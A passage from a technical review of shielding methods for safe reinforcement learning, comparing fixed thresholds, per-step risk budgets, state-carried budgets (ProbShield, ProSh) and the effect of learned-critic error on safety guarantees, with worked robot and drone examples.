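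A fixed penalty is simpler, but the designer has to guess its size. Goodall and Belardinelli also trained a Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty and added a standard form of reward shaping, which gives intermediate signals to speed up learning. The shaping upset the balance between penalty and reward so much that the agent settled on the safest policy and received no reward.

### Rejecting actions above a threshold

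A shield can enforce a limit at every step, including during training. The simplest rule executes the task policy's action if $\rho(s,a)\le c$ and otherwise calls the backup policy. With an exact critic, the probability of failure is at most $c$ if the backup policy takes over for the rest of the run after an admitted action.

But the task policy can propose another such action at the next step, so the risks add up, as they did at the ten doorways. If a run contains $n$ admitted actions and each fails independently with probability $c$, the total risk is

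$$1-(1-c)^n$$

If a policy takes twenty admitted actions with a risk of 1% each, the total risk is $1-0.99^{20}\approx18\%$. With three hundred such actions, it is 95%. Keeping the total at 1% over twenty actions would require a threshold of about 0.05%, and the designer would have to know in advance how many risky actions the policy will take.

Some shields compare an action's risk with the lowest risk achievable in that state. This avoids blocking every action in a state where some risk is unavoidable, but it does not limit the total risk over a run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk of failure. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one risky action gives a total risk of 19%, and taking two gives 27.1%.

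If the limit is 20%, the agent may take the risky action in the second stage only if it did not take one in the first. A shield based only on the current state cannot apply this rule, so it must either forbid one of the two actions outright or exceed the limit. To avoid both, a shield needs a record of the risks already taken.

Thresholds can also make behaviour erratic. Rao and colleagues point out that a shield which intervenes only near the boundary of the safe region produces jerky motion if the task policy keeps steering the system towards that boundary. The backup policy steers it back each time, and the cycle repeats.

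### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every possible task policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. If the limit is zero, a shield can do both by blocking exactly those actions that make an avoidable failure possible. Heck and colleagues prove that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in every environment.

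The counterexample has five states. In one version, a lift takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and an unsafe route, on which the robot is certain to fail. The probability of failure may not exceed 50%, so a policy may take the unsafe route on one floor but not on both.

Suppose the robot arrives on the first floor and its policy proposes the fatal route. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a policy that takes the fatal route only on the first floor, which meets the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal route on the second floor, because otherwise a policy that takes the fatal route on both floors would fail every time. But then the shield interferes with a policy that takes the fatal route only on the second floor, which also meets the limit.

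A probability limit covers everything the policy might do, but a shield observes only one run and has no information about what the policy would have done on the other floor. The critic's values are exact in this example, so a more accurate critic would not help.

A designer can respond by assuming the best or the worst about the unobserved branches. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the risk that the policy has added:

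$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(\rho_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-\rho_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable violation probability, $d_k$ is the policy's choice at step $k$ (possibly a random mixture of actions), and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path so far. The shield allows a choice if the total stays at or below $\epsilon-\rho_{\min}(s_0)$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the violation probability.

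This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can let through policies that do not. In the lift example, the fatal route on either floor adds $0.5\times1=0.5$, which equals the permitted total. The shield therefore allows it on both floors, and the robot always fails. The factor $\Pr(h_k)$ makes the problem worse in noisy systems. After 20 coin flips, each path has a probability of about one in a million, so even a choice that makes failure certain adds almost nothing to the total.

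The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as dangerously as possible in the branches it has not observed. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than the most dangerous policy, and allows risky choices only once this total is large enough to guarantee that the policy stays within the limit. This makes every shielded policy safe, but the shield blocks the fatal route on both floors. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it allowed the same actions as the zero-risk shield, so the extra calculation had no benefit.

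A saturated shield is safe for every policy and could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The lift example has many such shields, and choosing between them means choosing which safe policies to give up. One shield allows the fatal route only on the first floor, and another allows it only on the second. A third allows it on the first floor with probability at most $p$ and on the second with probability at most $1-p$, so the total risk is at most $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$.

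Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm that computes one directly. They start from the zero-risk shield and add permissions one at a time, each allowing a particular choice after a particular history. The algorithm calculates the risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow, and keeps the new permission only if this risk is within the limit. The order matters because a useless permission added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one.

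The algorithm can take its histories from a log or collect them while the agent runs. If it collects them during a run, it has to wait until the run ends before updating the shield. Otherwise, a robot that reached either the first or the second floor would be allowed to take the fatal route there, and it would fail every time even though each updated shield would be safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a power-management task and on drone deliveries over two maps. The table shows results for an agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell for a shield gives the resulting violation probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

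| Task | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Fixed extra risk per step | Built during runs | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% |

The fixed allowance had no effect on the first two tasks. On the large drone map it did better than any other shield, but only by luck. When an agent acted at random on the same map with a limit of 5%, the violation probability was 10.1%. The constructed shields stayed within the limit everywhere, but they need a complete model of the environment, and in most tests they took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness.

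### Dividing the permitted risk among the steps

The RECREG shield replaces the fixed threshold with a sequence of risk budgets $\epsilon_0,\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\dots$ whose sum is at most $\epsilon$. At step $t$ it admits an action if $\rho(s_t,a_t)<\epsilon_t$ and otherwise calls the backup policy. For runs of known length $T$, each budget can be $\epsilon/T$. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

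$$\epsilon_t=\frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}$$

which adds up to $\epsilon$ over infinitely many steps but shrinks quickly. With a limit of 5%, the shield can admit an action with a risk of 3% at the first step, but only 0.0003% at the hundredth.

Their theorem shows that if the backup policy's risk is below $\epsilon$ from every starting state and the budgets sum to at most $\epsilon$, then the shielded policy violates the specification with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever actions the task policy proposes.

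A direct calculation gives a weaker bound. Consider $\rho(s_t)$, the backup policy's risk from the current state, as the run unfolds. It is 1 after a violation and 0 if the run ends safely, so its average at the end of the run is the violation probability. While the backup policy is in control, the average of $\rho$ over the possible next states equals $\rho(s_t)$, because this is the Bellman equation for the backup policy. When the shield admits action $a_t$, that average is $\rho(s_t,a_t)$ instead. The expected risk therefore changes only at admitted actions, and adding up the changes gives

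$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\rho(s_0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,:\,a_t\text{ admitted}}\big(\rho(s_t,a_t)-\rho(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the risk that was present at the start. The second is the risk that the admitted actions added. Each of those actions adds less than $\epsilon_t$, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\rho(s_0)+\sum_t\epsilon_t$$

The theorem's assumptions limit each of these two terms to $\epsilon$. Together they guarantee only $2\epsilon$.

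The proof in Goodall and Belardinelli's appendix reaches $\epsilon$ by leaving out part of the starting risk. They consider the last step $t$ at which the shield admitted a task action, and correctly take the risk from then on to be below $\epsilon_t$. For earlier steps, they add up the budgets $\epsilon_0,\dots,\epsilon_{t-1}$. But the backup policy may have acted at some of those steps because no action had a risk below the budget. They count the backup policy's own risk only in runs where the shield never admits a task action.

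A two-step example shows that the violation probability can exceed the stated limit. The limit is 10%, with a budget of 5% for each step. A robot starts on an icy ramp, where every action has a 9% chance of sending it over the edge. If it gets down, it can take a shortcut with a 4% risk or a slow route with none. The backup policy's total risk is 9%, below the limit, and the budgets add up to 10%, so both assumptions hold. On the ramp every action exceeds the 5% budget, and the backup policy takes over. On level ground the shield admits the shortcut. The total risk is

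$$0.09+0.91\times0.04\approx12.6\%$$

With other budgets and risks, the total can come close to twice the limit when the limit is small.

Requiring the budgets to add up to at most $\epsilon-\rho(s_0)$ fixes the theorem. In the ramp example, the two steps then share a budget of 1%, so the shield would reject the shortcut. If the backup policy has no risk at the start, the theorem holds as stated.

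The calculation also supports a more permissive rule. Since only added risk matters, the shield can admit any action for which $\rho(s_t,a_t)-\rho(s_t)\le\epsilon_t$, and the bound with the corrected sum stays the same. On the ramp, no action adds risk, so this rule could admit any action the task policy proposes, while RECREG's rule rejects them all.

Equal budgets are usually too strict, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge. In practice they carry unspent risk forward. After each step, they subtract the probability of an immediate violation and rescale the remainder to account for the run having survived. If $p_t$ is the immediate risk, the new budget is

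$$\epsilon_{t+1}=\frac{\epsilon_t-p_t}{1-p_t}$$

They do not subtract the whole of $\rho(s_t,a_t)$, because that would count future risk again at later steps.

This works only when a violation immediately follows the dangerous action. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a driving manoeuvre has a just under 1% chance of leaving a car too close to an obstacle to stop, so that it crashes one step later. The manoeuvre's immediate risk is zero, so a car that is still at a safe distance afterwards keeps its whole budget. It can repeat the manoeuvre, and after twenty repetitions the total risk is again about 18%. The theorem does not cover this case, because the budgets used at each step no longer add up to the limit.

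### Carrying the budget in the state

To prevent this, the shield has to count the risk the car took against its risk budget, even if the car survives. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this by giving each possible next state its own budget. Later work calls the method ProbShield.

The state becomes a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the violation probability still permitted from $s$ onwards. A run starts with $q=\epsilon$. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action and a new budget $q'(s')$ for each state that might come next. Its choices have to satisfy two conditions:

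$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the lowest achievable violation probability from $s'$, or a slightly higher value. The first condition keeps the average new budget from exceeding the current one. The second prevents the agent from assigning a budget lower than any policy can achieve. In the driving example, a car that can no longer stop needs a budget of 1. If the limit is 1% and the car has a 1% chance of ending up in that state, the agent has to assign a budget of zero to the safe state, so a car that reaches the safe state cannot repeat the manoeuvre.

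The guarantee holds because the average of $q$ starts at $\epsilon$ and never rises, and $q$ has to be 1 in an unsafe state, where $\beta$ is 1. The probability of having reached an unsafe state is therefore never more than the average of $q$, which is at most $\epsilon$. The bound needs no separate term for the starting risk, because the method requires $\beta(s_0)\le\epsilon$ and the initial budget already includes that risk.

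Suppose the delivery robot takes the short way under a limit of 1%. It can assign a budget of 0 to the dry corridor and 0.1 to the wet one, since $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If it gets wet, a budget of 0.1 means it can drive through the electrical room about 8% of the time, because $0.08\times1+0.92\times0.02\approx0.1$. The rest of the time it has to drive around.

The agent never has to mix more than two actions in this way. Only one constraint restricts its action probabilities, so every extreme point of the set of permitted action distributions is either a single action or a mixture of two. This makes the method easier to implement with a neural network.

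Every state the agent reaches must also offer a choice that satisfies both conditions. If $\beta$ is exact, the safest action always satisfies them. If $\beta$ is an approximation, it must be an inductive upper bound, meaning it is at least as large as its own Bellman update in every state. The safest action according to $\beta$ then fits within the budget at the current step and every later one. Ordinary value iteration starting from zero is unsuitable because it approaches the true risk from below. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes a bound from above.

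With an exact $\beta$, the best policy under the shield is provably the best of all policies that meet the risk limit. With an approximate $\beta$, the loss in reward goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches the true values, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent in ProbShield supplies information that a shield lacks when it receives only the proposed action. In the lift example, the agent has to commit to a division of its 50% budget between the floors before the lift moves. It can assign 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Every safe policy corresponds to some division.

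Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, under this shield in six small environments. The largest was a Pacman game with over 100,000 states relevant to safety. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially where the direct path was dangerous and it had to find a detour. PPO-Lagrangian and a related constrained method learned to stay within the limit but earned less reward than ProbShield, which had the advantage of being given the transition probabilities relevant to safety.

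### RECREG and ProbShield compared

Goodall and Belardinelli later compared ProbShield with a version of RECREG that is also given the transition probabilities, so both methods could use exact risks. In the media streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and loses a point each time it fills the buffer quickly, so a reward closer to zero is better.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG reward | RECREG safety | ProbShield reward | ProbShield safety |
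|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Gridworld with the 22-state rule | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every environment. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger action space, since its agent must choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action. In theory, ProbShield can find the best safe policy, which RECREG's rule may exclude, but RECREG's easier training apparently mattered more in these tests. The only safety shortfalls were RECREG's in media streaming and ProbShield's in the gridworld, both within one standard error of the requirement.

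However, the comparison may have been unfair to ProbShield. The listed settings give it a single risk limit of 1%, although media streaming permits 4% and bridge crossing 5%. If ProbShield used the 1% limit everywhere, it had to give up reward to be safer than those two tasks required. Its result in media streaming, exactly 99% safe, is consistent with this. The gridworld and Pacman results do not have this problem.

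The experiments also included two versions of RECREG that had to learn the risks. One estimates the transition probabilities, and the other learns a stack of finite-horizon critics. Each version met the safety requirements given with the results in five of nine tasks. A separate list of settings gives a looser requirement for three gridworld tasks, 97.5% instead of 99%. With that change, the version with critics succeeded in eight of all nine tasks.

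It failed clearly in small Pacman, where it avoided the ghost in 89.4% of runs. The version that estimates transition probabilities avoided it in 98.4% but earned a reward of only 0.06. With exact risks, RECREG avoided it in 99.7% and earned 0.995. All three used the same shielding rule, so the difference came from having to learn the risks.

### Building safety into the task value function

When a shield replaces an action, the task policy still has to learn something from the attempt. Recovery RL records the outcome as if the proposed action had caused it. Goodall and Belardinelli object that the task policy can then get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high rewards. RECREG instead changes the Bellman equation of the task policy:

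$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]&\text{if the shield admits }a\text{ in }s\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rewards in this method are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the policy has no reason to prefer a rejected action. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that this solution gives the best reward achievable with the admitted actions. The restriction also affects the values of earlier states. For example, a corridor loses its value if it leads only to a door that the shield prevents the agent from opening.

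Both conditions of the proof matter. In media streaming, rewards are 0 or −1, so a rejected action with value 0 would look better than a permitted one unless the designer first adds a constant to all rewards. The equation also uses a single set of permitted actions. If the risk budget changes during a run, that set changes too, and the value function would need the remaining budget as an input, as in ProbShield.

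Automaton-constrained Q-learning (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also puts safety into the task values. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, the method uses reward shaping and penalties so that the optimal policy is also safe once learning has converged, but it has no explicit guarantee before then. Penalties of this general kind can need to be very large. If unsafe policies can earn at most $G$ more than the best safe policy, and each breaks the rule with probability at least $p$, then a penalty greater than $G/p$ makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one. For example, if $G$ is 10 points and $p$ is 0.1%, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points. Such a large and rare penalty makes learning unstable, and the designer seldom knows $p$ in advance.

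Rao and colleagues combine the two objectives without a penalty. Their joint value function uses the safety margin as a ceiling on the task value. Leaving out the adversarial disturbance that their full version includes, the equation is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),\ell(s)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\;Y(s,a)\Big\}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\ell(s)$ the present margin and $Y(s,a)$ the safety critic's estimate of the worst future margin. Rao and colleagues interpret the value as the result of a game against an inspector. The agent collects reward until the inspector stops the run, at whatever moment is worst for the agent, and the safety value then replaces all further reward.

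With $\gamma$ close to 1, the value of an action is roughly the smaller of its expected return and its safety margin. An action with a return of 100 and a margin of −1 has a value of about −1. It ranks below any action whose return and margin are both positive, so no reward is large enough to offset a violation.

The scale of the margin still affects how well the agent performs its task. Suppose action A has a return of 5 and a margin of 2, and action B has a return of 3 and a margin of 4. Their joint values are 2 and 3, so the agent chooses B. If the designer measures margins in units half as large, the margins become 4 and 8, the joint values become 4 and 3, and the agent chooses A. Both actions are safe, but the agent's choice between them depends on the unit of measurement. Rao and colleagues therefore scale the margin to match the size of the task returns.

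The critic $Y$ measures the margin of the policy that the joint values produce, and those values depend on $Y$, so the two functions have to be learned together. When either the policy or the critic is held fixed, the update to the other is a contraction and has one solution. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the agent's preferred action and change its margin abruptly. Rao and colleagues therefore have the safety critic learn much faster than the joint values, so that it can keep up with the changing policy. For finite problems, they prove that this procedure converges to a set of optimal solutions, at which the policy stays safe at all times and earns the best reward achievable within its safe set.

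The result depends on the margin critic having the correct sign, and random dynamics or a discount factor well below 1 can make the sign wrong. The equation also has no parameter for a permitted level of risk, so it suits a requirement of no violations better than a limit of 1%. Rao and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on continuous-control tasks with adversarial disturbances and found near-zero violations after training. The result is not guaranteed before convergence, so the agent can still break the rule while it learns.

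## How critic error changes the guarantee

The guarantees for constraints and shields assumed an exact critic. A learned critic makes errors, and their effect depends on how often a method relies on its estimates. Let $\hat\rho$ be the critic's estimate of the violation probability $\rho$, and let $\eta$ be the largest amount by which the critic underestimates it, so that $\rho\le\hat\rho+\eta$ for every state and action. A critic with $\eta=0.01$ is very accurate by usual machine learning standards and good enough to limit the risk of a whole policy, but it gives no guarantee for a shield that checks 200 actions in a row.

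### A limit on the whole policy

A CMDP constraint depends on a single number, the policy's expected cost. With a single cost of 1 per violating run, this is the violation probability $J_c(\pi)$. Suppose training ends with a policy whose estimated violation probability $\hat J_c(\pi)$ is at most $d$. If the estimate is too low by at most $\eta$, then

$$J_c(\pi)\le\hat J_c(\pi)+\eta\le d+\eta$$

With a limit of 5% and an error of one percentage point, the true probability is at most 6%, however long the runs are.

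The estimate has to hold for the policy that the system finally runs. An optimiser compares many policies and tends to keep one whose risk the estimate understates. Fresh runs of the finished policy avoid this bias. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives a sufficient number of runs for an error of at most $\eta$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

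$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $\eta=0.01$ and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 runs.

In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) aim for every policy during training to satisfy the constraint, not only the last one. They derive how many episodes per update are enough for a safe policy to be followed by another safe policy, at a confidence level the designer chooses. The estimates can reuse episodes recorded under earlier policies. But the confidence level applies to each update separately, so 1,000 updates at 99% confidence could still produce about ten unsafe policies.

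Discounting magnifies critic error. A limit $d$ on discounted cost bounds the probability of a violation within $T$ steps by $d/\gamma^T$, so if the critic underestimates that cost by $\eta$, the bound rises by $\eta/\gamma^T$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=200$, an underestimate of 0.01 adds about 7.5 percentage points.

### A limit at every step

A shield relies on the critic again at every step. It admits an action if $\hat\rho(s_t,a_t)\le\epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the risk budget for that step, so the action's true risk can be as high as $\epsilon_t+\eta$. With an exact critic, the violation probability was at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the budgets. Now each admitted action can add up to $\eta$ more, so over $T$ steps

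$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\rho(s_0)+\sum_t\epsilon_t+T\eta$$

If a robot works for 200 steps with a total budget of 0.05, divided equally, each step gets 0.00025. With $\eta=0.01$, the last term is 2, which makes the bound useless because a probability can never exceed 1. Even an error as small as the step budget doubles the total from 0.05 to 0.10, so the critic's error has to be below 0.00025.

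The worst case can come close to this bound. If the critic gives a score of 0 to 200 successive actions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing an immediate failure, the shield admits them all, and the robot fails in $1-0.999^{200}\approx18\%$ of its runs. If each action has a 1% chance, it fails in 87%. Most tasks have fewer risky actions than this, and an error does harm only where the critic understates the risk of an action that the shield admits.

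Confirming such accuracy by experiment takes many runs. A tester could repeatedly put the robot in one state, make it take one action and let the backup policy finish the run. If the action's risk were 0.00025, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs would be $(1-0.00025)^n$, which falls to 5% at about $n=12{,}000$. A tester would therefore need about that many failure-free runs to establish, with 95% confidence, that a single action in a single state fits the step budget. An action with a true risk of 0.0002, which is within the budget, would pass this test only 9% of the time. The 18,400 runs in the earlier example measure the risk of a whole policy, though less precisely.

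A shield that carries its risk budget in the state has the same problem once its critic is learned. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, extend ProbShield to unknown environments. ProbShield needs the transition probabilities to check that the budgets of the possible next states average out correctly. ProSh lets the policy assign a budget $y$ to an action $a$, and then sets the next state's budget to

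$$y-\hat Q(s,a)+\hat Q(s')$$

where $\hat Q$ estimates the lowest achievable expected cost. If the robot reaches a more dangerous state than expected, $\hat Q(s')$ is high and the budget there is larger. If it reaches a safer state, the budget is smaller. With an exact critic, the two critic terms differ on average only by the cost of the step, so the budget stays correct. If the proposed actions need more than the available budget, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to make them fit.

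With a learned critic, both terms in this formula can be wrong. If the largest error is $\Delta$, each step can add up to $2\Delta$ to the expected budget, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shielded policy starting with budget $x_0$ has an expected discounted cost of at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

provided that $x_0$ is at least about as large as the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. At $\gamma=0.99$, the extra term is $200\Delta$, so the critic's error is again multiplied by 200.

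In robot control tasks from Safety Gymnasium, ProSh stayed under its cost limit throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit. On two tasks that required driving in circles, it stayed under the limit after a short initial period. The theorem can explain these results only if the critic was very accurate. With a cost limit of 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem would allow a cost of twice the limit if the critic's error were just 0.05.

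The error term also doubles, to $2T\eta$, for the more permissive shield that allows an action if $\rho(s,a)-\rho(s)$ is within the budget. This is because the critic can underestimate the risk of the action and overestimate the risk of the current state. If both estimates have the same bias, the errors cancel.

### From the Bellman residual to the value error

Nobody can measure $\eta$ directly, because the true values are unknown. Training reduces the Bellman residual instead, in the hope that the values then become accurate. Let $\kappa$ be the largest residual over all states and actions, and let $e$ be the largest difference between the critic's values and the true ones. The critic is within $\kappa$ of its own update. Because the discounted update is a contraction, its result is within $\gamma e$ of the true values, so

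$$e\le\kappa+\gamma e\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the value error $e$ can be 100 times the residual $\kappa$. Finite-horizon critics use no discount, but each critic's error can include the previous critic's error plus its own residual, so $e\le H\kappa$ over $H$ steps. Without a discount or a finite horizon, the residual does not bound the error, because a critic that labels every state unsafe can have a residual of zero.

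To keep the value error below 0.00025 over 200 steps, the residual $\kappa$ must be below 0.00000125. If a shield uses these values for 200 steps, combining the two bounds gives an extra risk of up to $200\times200\,\kappa=40{,}000\,\kappa$.

This is unnecessarily pessimistic. Instead of comparing the critic with the true values, one can follow the critic's own scores along a run. Let $\hat U(s)$ be its score for the backup policy's action in state $s$, and suppose that scores are never negative and are fixed at 1 in unsafe states. After an admitted action, the expected score of the next state is at most $\epsilon_t+\kappa$. After a backup action, it is at most $\hat U(s_t)+\kappa$. The expected score therefore rises by at most $\epsilon_t+\kappa$ per step, and because it is 1 after a violation,

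$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\hat U(s_0)+\sum_t\epsilon_t+T\kappa$$

A residual of 0.00005 now adds one percentage point over 200 steps, instead of the 200 points that the combined bounds would have added. An inductive upper bound removes the last term because its expected score never rises under the backup policy.

But the training loss doesn't measure the residual either. Training compares each score with a single observed outcome, while the residual compares it with the average over all possible outcomes. When the wet delivery robot drives around the electrical room, it drifts into it 2% of the time. The correct score of 0.02 has a residual of zero but a mean squared error of 0.0196 against individual outcomes. A score of 0, which misses the danger completely, has a mean squared error of 0.0200, so the two losses are nearly equal.

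Margins follow a similar rule. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, study networks that approximate the worst future margin in continuous time. If the network's error at the final time $T$ is at most $\epsilon_1$ and the residual of its differential equation is at most $\epsilon_2$ everywhere, the margin at time $t$ is wrong by at most

$$\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

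With an error of 1 cm at the end, a residual of 2 cm per second and five seconds remaining, the learned margin can be wrong by 11 cm.

A shield does not have to allow for this error again at every step if the system is deterministic or the margin already accounts for the worst disturbance. Any action with a learned margin above 11 cm then has a positive true margin, so the system can avoid a violation for the remaining time, no matter how many such actions it has already taken. In a noisy system without such a margin, every admitted action can leave a small probability of failure, and these probabilities add up.

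### From model error to risk error

Some shields estimate the transition probabilities and calculate the risk from them. Suppose that, for every state and action, the estimated distribution of the next state is within $\alpha$ of the true one in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. We can then run the real system and the model side by side so that, whenever they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They separate within $H$ steps with probability at most $H\alpha$, so their violation probabilities over those steps differ by at most $H\alpha$. This is a form of the simulation lemma.

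Goodall and Belardinelli use it in RECREG by requiring $\alpha\le\epsilon'/H$, which keeps the error in the calculated risk within $\epsilon'$. They prove that on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|\log(|A||S|/\delta)$ visits to each state-action pair are enough for this accuracy.

Suppose the robot with $H=200$ steps and a total budget of 0.05 has 1,000 states, and the designer allows half of each step's budget for error, so $\epsilon'=0.000125$. The factors in front of the logarithm then come to about $2.6\times10^{15}$ visits per pair. A simulator making a million visits per second would need about 80 years for one pair.

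The required number of visits is so large because longer runs both shrink the step budget and give model errors more time to accumulate. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of visits, so both effects are squared in the required number. If the horizon grows in proportion to the length of the run, doubling the length multiplies the required visits by 16.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) proves an earlier theorem that depends on $|S|^2$ instead of $|S|$, which adds another factor of 1,000 when there are 1,000 states. However, the theorem does not require visits to actions that the policy almost never takes, and the paper notes that the model may need to be accurate only in the states relevant to safety. This can help a lot in practice, since a robot rarely needs an exact model of how it moves across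 an empty hall.

The risk is also hard to calculate when the model has too many states for an exact computation. The shield can then estimate the risk by simulating runs in the model and counting the violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 290 million runs are enough to estimate one action's risk to within 0.000125, if a total error probability of 5% is divided among 200 steps. This is more runs than necessary when violations are rare, but even a sharper method would need far more than a robot can simulate between two actions.

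RECREG's proof for this sampled version also understates the error from the model. Goodall and Belardinelli put this error at $\epsilon'/2$ by averaging over paths of different lengths, and allow another $\epsilon'/2$ for sampling error. Suppose the real system has a probability $\epsilon'/H$ of failing at each step and the model has none. The model meets the accuracy condition, but its risk estimate over $H$ steps is too low by almost $\epsilon'$, so the total error can reach about $1.5\epsilon'$. Requiring the model to be twice as accurate fixes this but takes four times as many visits. The version that calculates the model's risk exactly is unaffected.

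These counts apply only to the tabular case. For images, RECREG uses a learned world model, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that this model is accurate enough.

### Why a low average loss is not enough

All these bounds use the largest error over states and actions, while training usually minimises an average. Solanki and colleagues warn that a network with a low average loss can still have much higher loss in some regions. They therefore add the largest error in each training batch to the loss, with a weight of 10% in the main phase of training and 30% in the final phase. This helps only with regions that the batches include.

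The shield and the policy make the problem worse because they choose actions by the critic's scores, which favours actions whose risk the critic understates. If ten actions each have a true risk of 0.05 and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest score is about 0.004 on average. A shield with a threshold of 0.02 should reject all ten, but each action has a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

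Sampling more actions makes the critic more likely to accept a dangerous one. If errors were independent and of the same size, at least one dangerous action would almost certainly pass among the 100 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues let their system sample. Real errors are less independent because a network gives similar actions similar scores, but training a policy for reward also pushes it toward actions that the critic wrongly accepts. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* attributes many of the violations during training to actions that combine high reward with underestimated cost.

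The way critics are combined can add to the bias. TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which is cautious for rewards but optimistic for costs. If both cost estimates are correct on average and have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lower one underestimates the cost by 0.017 on average. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reduce this bias in ProSh by mixing the lower estimate with the average of the two, but any weight on the lower estimate leaves some of the bias.

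Restricting or improving a policy also changes which states it visits, so a critic's average error can rise even if the critic stays the same. Suppose a log of 10,000 runs by the delivery robot contains only 100 trips by the short way, and the robot got wet on ten of them. The critic is accurate everywhere except in the wet corridor, where it scores driving through the electrical room at 0.03 instead of 1. If each run contributes one corridor decision to the test data, and the robot drove through the room on all ten wet runs, the average error is about 0.001. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action, and a task policy trained for speed learns to take the short way and drive through the room every time. The robot now gets wet and breaks its rule in 10% of its runs, and the average error rises to about 0.097.

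In general, if the new policy visits every state-action pair at most $C$ times as often as it appears in the data, the average error can grow by at most a factor of $C$. In this example, $C=100$. If the policy reaches a situation that is not in the data, no finite $C$ exists. Srinivasan and colleagues assume this does not happen. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit each policy update, which keeps the visited states from changing too abruptly, but many small updates can add up to a large change, so the critic needs new data during training.

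The largest error is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. In the calculation behind the term $T\eta$, only the understatements at admitted actions count, and they count in proportion to how often the shielded policy takes those actions. The exact extra term is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,:\,a_t\text{ admitted}}\max\{0,\ \rho(s_t,a_t)-\hat\rho(s_t,a_t)\}\Big]$$

where the average is over the shielded policy's own runs. A low average error is therefore enough if it is an average over these runs, but the training data usually come from other policies.

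### Tightening the threshold

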